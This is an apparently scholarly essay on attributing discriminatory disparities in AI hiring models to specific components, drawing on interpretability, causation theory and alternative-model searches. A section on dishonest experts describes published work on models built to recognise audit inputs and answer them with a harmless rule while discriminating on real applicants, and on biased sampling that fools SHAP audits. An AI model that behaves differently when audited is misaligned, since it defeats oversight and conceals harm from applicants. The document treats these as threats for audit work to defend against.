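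Philosophers still disagree about how far an effect can be divided among its causes. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance, the statistical method that biologists use to divide variation among causes, and argues that it is ill suited to measuring the strength of a cause. In related work, Northcott offers a definition of causal strength meant to cover both single cases and populations. The difference between the two matters here because an applicant who lacks both A and B cannot tell which one led to the rejection, yet across all applicants one feature may account for more of the variation in outcomes.

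Taylor (2006), in *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the distinction between statistical effects and measurable factors. We can know that two varieties of a crop grow differently without knowing which genes are responsible. Similarly, an analyst who attributes a large share of a disparity to one layer of a network still has to find out what that layer does.

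### When one part covers for another

Suppose a network reproduces the two-feature model with three internal units. Units 1 and 2 each reject anyone with an employment gap, and unit 3 rejects anyone without a referral. Disabling either unit 1 or unit 2 alone leaves the disparity at 30 points, because the other still rejects the same applicants. Disabling both reduces it to 15 points.

Lawyers commonly test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the thing blamed. By that test, neither unit contributed to the disparity, although together they account for half of it.

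Language models show this kind of redundancy. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they disabled the attention heads that copied the right name, other heads copied it instead, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. The models had not learned this from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

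In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they disabled single heads on ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied from one prompt to the next, sometimes overshooting. A step that rescales the network's running total could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger.

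These experiments used older models and involved no decisions about people, but they show that when ablating a component doesn't change a behavior, that is only weak evidence that the component didn't cause it. If an employer's expert disables a head and the disparity stays the same, the head may still have been producing the disparity before it was disabled.

### Repairs from tort law and computer science

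Tort law has long had a version of this problem. Two people each start a fire, the fires merge, and the combined fire burns down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Neither fire passes the but-for test, but letting both people escape liability seems absurd.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test in 1985 to deal with such cases. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the result. Given the actual applicants, unit 1 is enough to produce a 30-point gap regardless of the other units, so it is a cause, and so is unit 2.

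Unit 3 is not a cause of the 30-point gap under this test, because the gap is the same with or without it whenever either of the other units is working. But unit 3 is enough by itself to produce a gap of at least 15 points, so it is a cause of a disparity that large. Whether a unit counts as a cause therefore depends on how the harm is described. The test can also count too many units as causes. In a network that adds up thousands of small contributions, almost any unit that adds to the gap belongs to some set that is only just sufficient to produce it, and so counts as a cause.

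Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed degrees of responsibility in 2004. Their formula is

Responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on the part in question. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the network, the 30-point gap depends on unit 1 once unit 2 is off, so unit 1's responsibility is 1/2.

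Degrees of responsibility distinguish marginal contributors from decisive ones, but they are not shares of the disparity. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, for a total of 6. Degrees of responsibility also fall as redundancy rises. If ten units each rejected people with employment gaps, each unit would have a responsibility of 1/10, even though the network would reject the same applicants as it would with one. A court that required a minimum degree of responsibility would therefore favor models with more redundant units.

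The simplest repair is to name a set of units. A claimant who names units 1 and 2 together can show a 15-point cut with an ordinary but-for test. Finding the set is difficult, though. The smallest GPT-2 has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible trios, and a search may not stop until the set includes much of the network. The claimant also has to explain why the members make up one practice. Units 1 and 2 do because both reject people for having employment gaps. A set that a search program assembled only because it reduced the disparity would be harder to defend.

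### Contributions that cancel

A small total can hide large differences between groups. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measured this in medical image classifiers. The last step of each classifier is a weighted sum, so the difference between a group's average score and the overall average is exactly the sum of the differences in the individual terms. They made the comparison among patients with the same diagnosis. Their cancellation ratio is

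C = 1 − |sum of the differences| / sum of |each difference|

If one term differs by +6 and another by −5, the score differs by only 1, and C is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91.

The researchers trained 960 models on pictures of skin lesions and retinas. They compared training that penalised only differences in the output with training that also penalised differences in the terms. At the settings they selected, the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83 with the first method and between 0.29 and 0.46 with the second. The gap in error rates between groups also fell, by 9% to 39%, with almost no change in accuracy.

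The high ratios are partly expected, because any score with hundreds of terms will show some cancellation. The models' internal representation has 384 numbers, and if their differences were random in sign and similar in size, the ratio would average about 0.95. Penalising only the total also favours models in which the terms offset one another, so these figures may not apply to a model trained without such a penalty. The sum is exact only because the last step is linear.

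Kim would not let a claimant challenge a single term whose effect disappears in the total. She argues that if the algorithm as a whole does not disproportionately exclude a group, no discriminatory harm has occurred. Her argument seems right for a weighted sum, since no term rejects anyone by itself, but less convincing for a requirement that acts as a barrier, as the written test did in *Teal*.

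Cancellation is a problem even when the total is large. If two terms each add 20 points to a disparity and a third removes 10, the remaining 30 points can't be attributed to either of the first two in particular, though the claimant could still prove that both contributed.

### A disparity that no branch shows

A disparity can also appear in the total when none of the parts has one. In the well-known Berkeley admissions data, women were admitted at a lower rate overall because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell reported in 1975 that few departments showed a significant difference, and that those that did were about as likely to favour women as men.

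A model can do the same thing if it sorts applicants before it judges them, as a decision tree does at every split. Suppose a model sends some applicants to a lenient branch and the rest to a strict one:

| | Sent to the lenient branch | Selected by the lenient branch | Selected by the strict branch | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 25% | 64% | 24% | 34% |

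Each branch favours Group 2 by 4 points, but the model overall favours Group 1 by 16. An auditor who compared selection rates one branch at a time would find no disparity against Group 2.

This obstacle is the least serious. If the analyst sends the same proportion of each group to the lenient branch, Group 2 comes out 4 points ahead. The sorting is therefore a cause that a claimant can name. The auditor erred by comparing rates within the branches without changing how applicants were sorted into them.

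### Units with more than one function

Internal units rarely match the facts that a person would name. Suppose the score gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of ½, but the network holds this information in two units. Unit P equals A + B and unit Q equals A − B. The network computes

Score = ¾P + ¼Q = A + ½B

If the analyst disables P, the score becomes ¼A − ¼B, which counts a referral against the applicant. The original model never did that, so the experiment measures the behaviour of a model that nobody used, and the change in the disparity is weak evidence of what P contributed to the original disparity.

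An analyst can fix this by changing a combination of units. Half the sum of P and Q equals A, so adjusting that combination leaves B unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did something similar when they moved applicants to the midpoint of a race direction. But the analyst has to decide what to look for and needs examples that show it. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, argue that race is linked to innumerable variables, some of them so subtly that nobody could catalogue them. Their example is a lender's model that learns from where people shop and bank. An analyst who has found one race direction cannot be sure that nothing else in the network has the same effect.

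### When a system has separable parts

None of these obstacles shows that every network is inseparable. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the interactions between parts are weak compared with those inside each part. He imagined a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so for a short time we can study one room almost as if the others did not exist.

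An analyst can test whether a part of the model is nearly separate from the others by changing it while the other parts are in different states. If it is nearly separate, the change will have about the same effect on the disparity each time. The table shows this test for the two-feature model and its version with three internal units.

| Change | Smallest cut in the gap | Largest cut in the gap |
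|---|---|---|
| Give Group 2 the same rate of A as Group 1 | 18 points | 22.5 points |
| Drop the requirement for A | 15 points | 30 points |
| Drop the requirement for B | 0 points | 15 points |
| Disable one of the two units that enforce A | 0 points | 30 points |

The first change comes close to Simon's ideal. The effect of disabling one unit depends entirely on the rest of the network. All four rows describe models that select the same people, so separability depends on both the model and how the analyst divides it.

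In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson study how scientists divide up complex systems. Researchers usually begin by assuming that a system performs several distinct functions and that each has a location. Bechtel and Richardson defend this starting point because even its failure can reveal how the system is organised. But in a highly integrated system, what one part does depends on what the others are doing. They use neural networks as an example of systems in which there may be no part that performs a recognisable step of the task.

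The evidence from language models is mixed. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling one layer typically affected only a few later ones, which suggests that layers are fairly loosely coupled. Self-repair, in which later parts change what they do when an earlier one is missing, suggests the opposite. A court should therefore be sceptical of an expert who says that neural networks are inseparable by nature, or that software always has parts, unless the claim has been tested on the model in the case.

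### Conditions for a specific practice

The obstacles suggest four conditions that a component should meet before it counts as a specific practice. The statute does not list them, and no court has adopted them.

1. An analyst can change the component while leaving everything else as it was.
2. Its effect on the disparity has the same direction, and roughly the same size, whatever the state of the other components.
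3. It is still there, doing the same thing, after the developer retrains the model.
4. The employer or the developer could have chosen otherwise.

A set of parts can qualify if its members share a function. The third condition matters most when a claimant wants a court to order a change, because an order against a part that disappears at the next update achieves nothing. It matters less to someone seeking compensation for a past rejection, because a single version of the model caused that rejection. The fourth condition excludes parts that nobody could have selected or rejected, but it doesn't require the employer to have known about the effect.

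A claimant who tests the plausible candidates and finds that none qualifies has concrete evidence of inseparability, which supports the exception better than a general complaint that the model is a black box.

In the two-feature model, the requirement for an unbroken work history largely qualifies as a specific practice. The employer can drop it without changing the referral requirement, dropping it reduces the gap by 15 or 30 points, and somebody decided to ask about work history. The referral requirement fails the second condition, because dropping it doesn't reduce the gap while the work history requirement remains. In the large lending models that FinRegLab studied, even changing ten features together had little effect. Retraining can also shift weight from a feature to a close substitute, so a group of similar features may meet the third condition when no single feature does.

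An attention head usually meets only the first condition. The heads that Yasser and colleagues disabled to reduce bias among doctors also helped the model recognise nurses. A new training run starts from different random parameters, so the head in the same position may do something else. Even unrelated further training changed which connections Chandna and colleagues ranked as most important for bias. Developers also don't decide what a particular head will do.

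The choice of label comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only what the health care models predicted, and the Black share of the highest-risk patients nearly doubled. Any new model trained to predict cost would have the same target, and the developer could have picked a different one. The second condition is still unsettled because the effect of a label depends partly on which inputs the model has. The developer could settle it by retraining with both labels on several reasonable sets of inputs. If the disparity fell by a similar amount each time, the choice of label would qualify as a specific practice, even though no part of the finished network corresponds to it.

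## Whether two competent analysts would name the same part

In a lawsuit over a hiring model, the claimant and the employer will usually each hire an expert to examine the model. If both experts use methods their colleagues accept but name different parts as the cause of the disparity, a judge has little reason to believe either of them. The main empirical dispute about attribution is how often this would happen.

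Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a model is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Analysts need to agree on the standard before comparing explanations, because answers to different questions can differ without conflicting. In the two-feature model, referrals accounted for different shares of the disparity depending on whether the analyst equalised the groups' rates or dropped a requirement, and both answers were correct.

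### Disagreement about features

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues proposed ways to measure disagreement between methods that explain the same prediction. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) summarises these measures as checking whether two methods pick the same important features, rank them in the same order and agree on whether each one raises or lowers the score. A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction when the analyst changes the baseline, which is the reference input that the method compares with the real one.

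*GRANITE* (2026) traces much of this disagreement to the way methods handle interactions and correlated features. In the two-feature model, 15 of the 30 points disappear only if the employer drops both requirements. A method could give those points to neither feature, split them evenly, or credit them in full to each. Employment gaps and referrals would then receive 15 and 0 points, 22.5 and 7.5, or 30 and 15. All three methods rank employment gaps first, but only the last two attribute any of the disparity to referrals.

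Correlated features raise a different problem. Suppose a model ignores one question on the application form, but applicants' answers to it closely track their answers to another question that the model uses. Methods that fill in missing answers based on which answers usually occur together can attribute part of the disparity to the ignored question, while methods that fill in each answer independently attribute none of it to that question. Title VII concerns a practice that the employer "uses", which is a good reason to prefer the second kind of method here.

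Two analysts can get different results even when they run the same program. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, samples feature combinations and matches the exact values only in the limit of infinite samples. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that SHAP's values are guaranteed to be stable only under restrictive assumptions, including a smooth model. A hiring decision isn't smooth, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

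An analyst who can't inspect a vendor's model may instead fit a substitute that makes the same predictions. This is risky because *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model can make the same predictions but differ in which features matter.

### What no attribution method can do

Better software can't remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for model types about as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and other complete, linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a score responds when one feature changes. A method is complete if its attributions for an applicant add up to the gap between that applicant's score and a baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution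 depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model's score depends only on years of experience, an applicant with five years scores 6, and the average score is 4. Completeness requires attributing the whole difference, +2, to experience. But the score could be rising at five years in one such model and falling in another, so the applicant can't learn from the attribution whether another year of experience would raise the score.

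The theorem is a worst-case result. It allows for every model that a flexible network could represent and assumes nothing about the data or the training. It doesn't apply to linear models, and it concerns changes to one applicant's features, not group disparities. Still, a similar problem arises in the two-feature model, where referrals get a Shapley share even though dropping them alone would not narrow the gap. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For a claimant, that means running the applicants through the model without the challenged requirement, which is simpler than a Shapley calculation and closer to the legal question.

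A later theorem concerns rankings. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete. "Complete" here means only that the ranking puts every feature in order. (They describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

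Their proof starts with two equally accurate models from different training runs, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so it isn't stable. The only stable answer is a tie, which isn't a complete ranking. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models made reversals rare, with equally important features reported as tied.

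They conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are collinear. That goes too far for a claim about past decisions, because only one of those models rejected the applicant and its ranking doesn't change. Their conclusion is much stronger against an expert who retrains the model, or who says the employer's way of building models always makes one feature the main cause. The tie is another reason to name a family of related features instead of a single one.

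### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of identifiability for parts inside a network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two layers of three internal units to output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs was true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They called a circuit perfect if it gave the right output for every input with the rest of the network removed.

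They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to interpret each unit as a simple logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Interventions on the network confirmed 159 such matches, including some for each procedure.

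Suppose a claimant challenges a network whose inputs are two traits, X and Y. One expert might say that the network selects people with either trait and then removes those with both. Another might say that it separately identifies people with only X and people with only Y. The experts describe different steps inside the network, but they agree on its result for every applicant.

As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but neither that nor preferring the smallest circuit singled out one interpretation.

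These counts are high partly because a circuit could count as perfect even if it contained parts it didn't need, so some of the 85 may be padded versions of others. The networks were also far smaller than any hiring model, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should have to show why.

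### Thousands of defensible analyses of one model

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents explaining the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts would file compatible accounts if they studied the same model with the same tool but different settings.

Mahale used the smallest GPT-2 and the task in which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found backup attention heads, which is to pick the right name to end sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published software, and fixed the plan before running the main experiment. A short program then summarised each circuit by where in the network it located the behaviour and how many components it involved, such as "late layers, sparse".

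One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the rest found none that met the required standard. Mahale then compared every pair of results. The flip rate is the share of pairs that led to different statements:

Flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that led to a given statement, and the sum runs over all statements. The table shows the flip rate for pairs of analysts who make the same choice on one point and may differ on the others.

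| Choice that both analysts share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| How to score a circuit's performance | 59.4% |
| How to disable a connection | 70.1% |
| What the search tries to optimise | 70.2% |
| How strict to be about circuit size | 70.7% |
| Which altered prompts to compare with | 70.9% |
| How to word the prompts | 72.3% |
| Which prompts to sample | 73.1% |

No single rule would fix the problem. The analyses most often placed the behaviour in the early layers (41.1%), followed by the late layers (28.5%). The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

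The 73.2% figure overstates how often experts would disagree about location, because many statements differed partly in the circuit size they gave. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits was 38.2%, so the search had found something real. But it would still be a serious problem in court if experts contradicted each other about location more than a quarter of the time.

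Mahale tested whether the circuits did the same job despite looking different by checking whether pairs of them got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

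Mahale argues that the weight of such evidence should be measured before anyone relies on it, but does not call it worthless. Under the proposed rule, a regulator would accept a statement only if at least 80% of defensible analyses led to it, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions. The only statement that came close to 80% was a simplified version with two possible answers, which reached 73%.

### Different circuits that do the same job

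Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They gave five language models sequences of unrelated words in which one part was repeated, and each model had to copy the word that had come next the first time. For each model, they searched for circuits separately at four levels of word frequency, from rare to common, and with a mixture, running each search three times, which produced 75 circuits in total.

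Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for different kinds of words shared between 37% and 76% of their connections, depending on the model. When they added the connections found only for one kind of word to a shared core, those connections helped with other words 81% to 97% as much as with that kind. An analyst who looked only at the overlap might miss this and conclude that the network handles rare words in its own way. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches for the same kind of word, yet the resulting circuits worked about equally well on one another's test examples.

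They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow two separate rules, confirmed that the rules used different parts, and ran the same analysis. This time the circuits for one rule did not help with the other, so the tests are unlikely to treat all circuits as equivalent.

Mahale and Bayat Makou et al. both reject the idea that one search finds the only circuit for a task. They disagree about whether the differences between circuits matter, partly because their studies were designed differently. Mahale changed the analyst's settings, while Bayat Makou et al. mostly kept the settings fixed and changed the words. The circuits also differed in quality. A third of Mahale's had ten connections out of 32,491, and circuits that small were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names. There is no reason to expect two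 circuits that can't do the task to succeed on the same examples. Outside their smallest model, Bayat Makou et al.'s circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

The measures of agreement differ too. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, outside the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, compared with Mahale's 60.3%. But the circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, and two circuits that made mistakes independently would then agree on about 79% to 92% of examples. This level of agreement therefore does not establish that the circuits work in the same way. Better evidence is that their connections help with other words. Repeating Mahale's experiment with only the circuits that perform well would settle more of the dispute.

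Many circuits would not be a problem for a claimant if they all performed the same function, because the expert could name that function and offer any one of the circuits as an example. If the circuits behave differently, the expert has to explain why the chosen one represents the employer's model.

### Groups of neurons and the roles of attention heads

Researchers often alter a group of neurons, observe that the model's answer changes, and show that altering random neurons has no such effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested what this proves by selecting groups of 12 neurons and trying all 4,096 subsets of each.

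One set of questions required two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The answer is Scar, and the main character is Simba. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the main character, which pushed the models towards "Simba". Across three models, this reversed the preference in 28 of 32 such questions, while copying random neurons' activations never did.

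The full group was rarely necessary, as between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each reverse the preference. Two analysts could therefore name entirely different neurons and both have a successful experiment. Such pairs seemed to be more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the data.

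Another experiment shows why random controls aren't enough. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they held information about any particular city. An expert who claims that some neurons respond to race should replace those neurons' activations with activations from other applicants of the same race. If that changes the scores as much as using activations from applicants of a different race, the neurons' effect isn't specific to race.

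Analysts could also agree on a part but disagree about what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether disabling an attention head damages performance, whether a probe can read the task from the head, whether restoring its activation repairs the damage, and whether moving that activation to another prompt also moves the computation. One head in Qwen passed the first three tests on questions about adding and subtracting times.

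When Quirke copied this head's activation from an addition question to a subtraction question, the score for the addition answer rose by 1.21. Copying it from another subtraction question raised that score by 1.34, so the head carried something broader than an instruction to add. None of the heads given the full set of tests passed the last one. Quirke does not conclude that no head could pass it, because the experiments covered only about half of the planned combinations of model and task, and it is uncertain whether the method would detect such an effect in these models.

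This doesn't contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, because the two studies use "transfer" to mean different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the same connections could do the same task with different words, while Quirke tested whether one head's activity could make the model do a different task.

### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against one kind of instability. Their method repeats the search 1,000 times, each time randomly leaving out some of the examples used to find the circuit. In the standard version for images, it keeps a part that appears in more than 95% of the searches, rejects one that is absent from more than 95%, and makes no decision about the others. The guarantee covers a number of changes to the examples, r:

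r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required level of agreement and p is the probability of leaving out each example. When τ is 0.95 and p is 0.6, r is 1, so the method's decisions about the parts it keeps or rejects will stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces one example. Larger sets of examples can extend the guarantee to as many as 59 changes.

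Leaving out the unstable parts also improved the circuits. In an image model, the certified circuits correctly recognised 95% of pictures, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. This is good evidence that some instability comes from parts that don't belong in the circuit.

The guarantee for a certified circuit doesn't cover the choice of search method, performance measure or way of disabling parts. In Mahale's experiment, analysts who used the same sample of prompts still made different statements 73.1% of the time. Two experts could each present a certified circuit and still disagree because they had chosen different performance measures.

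### Choosing or engineering a favourable answer

A dishonest expert paid by one side can also try many settings and report only the one that helps that side. The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn warned in 2011 that this kind of undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. Mahale's results leave plenty of room for this, since 48% of the analyses pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones. The choice of measure even affected whether an analysis found a circuit at all, with one measure producing a circuit in 99.7% of analyses and another in only 22%.

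An employer could even build a model to mislead the analyst. Dylan Slack and colleagues built such a model in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). These two programs test a model on altered applications, many of which look unlike real ones, so the researchers included a detector for them. Their model discriminated by race on real applications and used a harmless rule on artificial ones, so the explanation pointed to the harmless feature.

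Fairwashing is the related practice of making an unfair model look fair by explaining it with a more acceptable one. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019, searched for simple rules that closely matched a model's decisions but appeared less discriminatory. An employer could present such rules as an honest summary of the model even though they omit the cases that matter most.

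*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Gabriel Laberge and colleagues, 2022) later described a form of manipulation that is harder to spot. It showed that a company could leave its model unchanged and choose a slightly unrepresentative sample of people for the comparison. This reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive feature, and the sample still passed the auditor's statistical checks. The best defence is for the other side to draw its own sample and run it through the model that made the decisions.

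Neither trick changes the disparity in the employer's actual decisions, so both are much less of a threat to a claimant who challenges the whole model than to one who has to prove which feature was responsible.

### What a credible filing would need

Mahale's protocol is a good starting point for expert evidence. The analyst lists the settings that a competent person could defend, gives a published source for each, and writes the program that will turn results into a conclusion. The analyst then reports how often the conclusion holds across all the listed settings. In a lawsuit, both experts should exchange these lists before either sees any results. Otherwise, one side could add dozens of nearly identical analyses that favour it and claim that most of the evidence agrees.

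The percentage of analyses that agree is not the probability that their conclusion is true, because all of them could share the same flaw. A civil claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and 60% agreement among analyses wouldn't meet that standard by itself.

The filing should include random controls with the same number of parts. For internal parts, it should also include controls that replace the parts' activity with values from similar applicants. It should report any analysis that failed or found nothing. More than half of Mahale's combinations produced no circuit, and a reader who saw only the successful ones would not know that.

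The experts should report a range. If those in the two-feature case agree in advance to count both ways of neutralising a feature, in either order, the range is 15 to 30 points for employment gaps and 0 to 15 for referrals. The claimant can then say that employment gaps contributed under every agreed method, but not that referrals did. If the law asks only about dropping a requirement, the experts should leave out the other calculation, even if including it would give one side a more favourable range.

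Finally, the other side's expert must be able to repeat the analysis. That requires access to the version of the model that made the decisions, its threshold, the applicants' data and the analysis code, under a confidentiality order if necessary. If an employer withholds these, a court has good reason to give its expert's attribution little weight.

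## Whether testing alternative models can replace naming a cause

A claimant may be able to avoid an expert dispute over which part of a model produced the disparity by showing that the employer could have used another model that predicts just as well and has a smaller gap between groups. *Griggs* described the aim of Title VII as removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment. If that is the law's only aim, proof that a barrier was unnecessary might be enough. On the opposing view, the statute makes employers liable for what a practice causes, and showing that a better model exists doesn't identify the practice.

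### Many models for one task

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for alternatives on model multiplicity, which means that many models can perform a task about equally well but make different predictions about individuals. This happens because imperfect models can make errors about different people.

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would do the job well. One model wrongly selects 20 people from Group 1 and wrongly rejects 20 from Group 2, so it selects 70 people from Group 1 and 30 from Group 2. A second model wrongly selects ten people and wrongly rejects ten in each group, so it selects 50 from each. Both models are correct for 80% of applicants, but the gap in selection rates is 40 percentage points with the first model and zero with the second.

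Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find it. A search has roughly these steps:

1. Decide how large a difference in accuracy would matter in practice.
2. Train many candidates, varying the inputs, the data preparation, the settings or the seed.
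3. Discard the candidates that are not accurate enough.
4. Compare the groups' selection rates under the remaining models, using data kept out of training.
5. Choose the model with the smallest gap and check it on fresh data.

This resembles a multiverse analysis, but the developer wants a better model and doesn't need to know what each choice contributed.

Two examples suggest that searching for alternative models can work. Amanda Coston and colleagues studied a tool for predicting reoffending and found models within 1% of the original's accuracy whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% lower. At Upstart, an online lender, an independent monitor found several models that performed comparably to the original and had less disparate impact. However, a search may not find a large improvement, especially if the original model makes few errors, because there are then few errors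 to redistribute.

### When a search has gone far enough

Sceptics object that a firm can always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. The firm stops when

Expected reduction in the disparity from one more model ≤ c / b

Here c is the cost of training a model and b is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If a model costs $1,000 to train and the firm values each percentage point of reduction at $50,000, it can stop once the next model is expected to reduce the disparity by no more than 0.02 percentage points. The firm can't know this expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability.

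In tests on credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough. After that, each new model improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several tests the improvement was already very small before the tenth. The firm could show this calculation to a court.

The guarantee covers only the training procedure that the firm fixed in advance. A firm that varied only the seed could prove that trying more seeds was pointless without having tried a better label. Hays and colleagues recommend moving on to other parts of the process at that point. The firm also chooses b, the value it places on a smaller disparity, so a court would want to know why it chose that value.

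### What counts as a better model

Claimants can also abuse a search for alternative models. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that someone with the employer's records can almost always construct a rule that seems to beat the employer's model. For example, a rule could select everyone in the development data with a good recorded result, and every later applicant. It would make no mistakes on the development data and have no disparity among the later applicants, but no employer could use it. A flexible network can memorise records in much the same way.

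Developers detect memorisation by testing a model on data it has not seen. Laufer and colleagues point out that no such data remain once a case reaches court. They would therefore ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to match the original's accuracy and have a significantly smaller disparity on new applicants. This is easiest to judge when the two models are of the same type. A court could also withhold some of the development records from the claimant's expert until the expert has chosen a model.

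An employer might respond that some disparity is unavoidable because more members of one group are qualified. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only of very good models. They define a model's utility as the share of qualified people it selects minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ is the relative cost of a wrong selection. A rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the original's utility is no higher than

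U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (q₁ − q₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and q₁ and q₂ are the qualified shares of each group, with q₁ > q₂. If each group has 1,000 people, the qualified shares are 60% and 40%, and λ is 1, then U* is 0.8. A model that selects 85% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people has a utility of 0.75, which is below U*, so an equally useful rule with no disparity exists.

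The theorem shows that a fairer rule is possible, but it doesn't supply one that an employer could use. The proof relies on knowing who is qualified, which is what the employer is trying to predict. Finding the least discriminatory rule is also NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. However, a developer with full information about the population can efficiently find a rule very close to the least discriminatory one. A court could therefore ignore tiny improvements and still expect a developer to find large ones.

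Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models for each combination of data, model type and source of variation to see what simple searches achieve. They drew 100 models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate on the census records used to predict income. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

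| Model and what varied | Change in the gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
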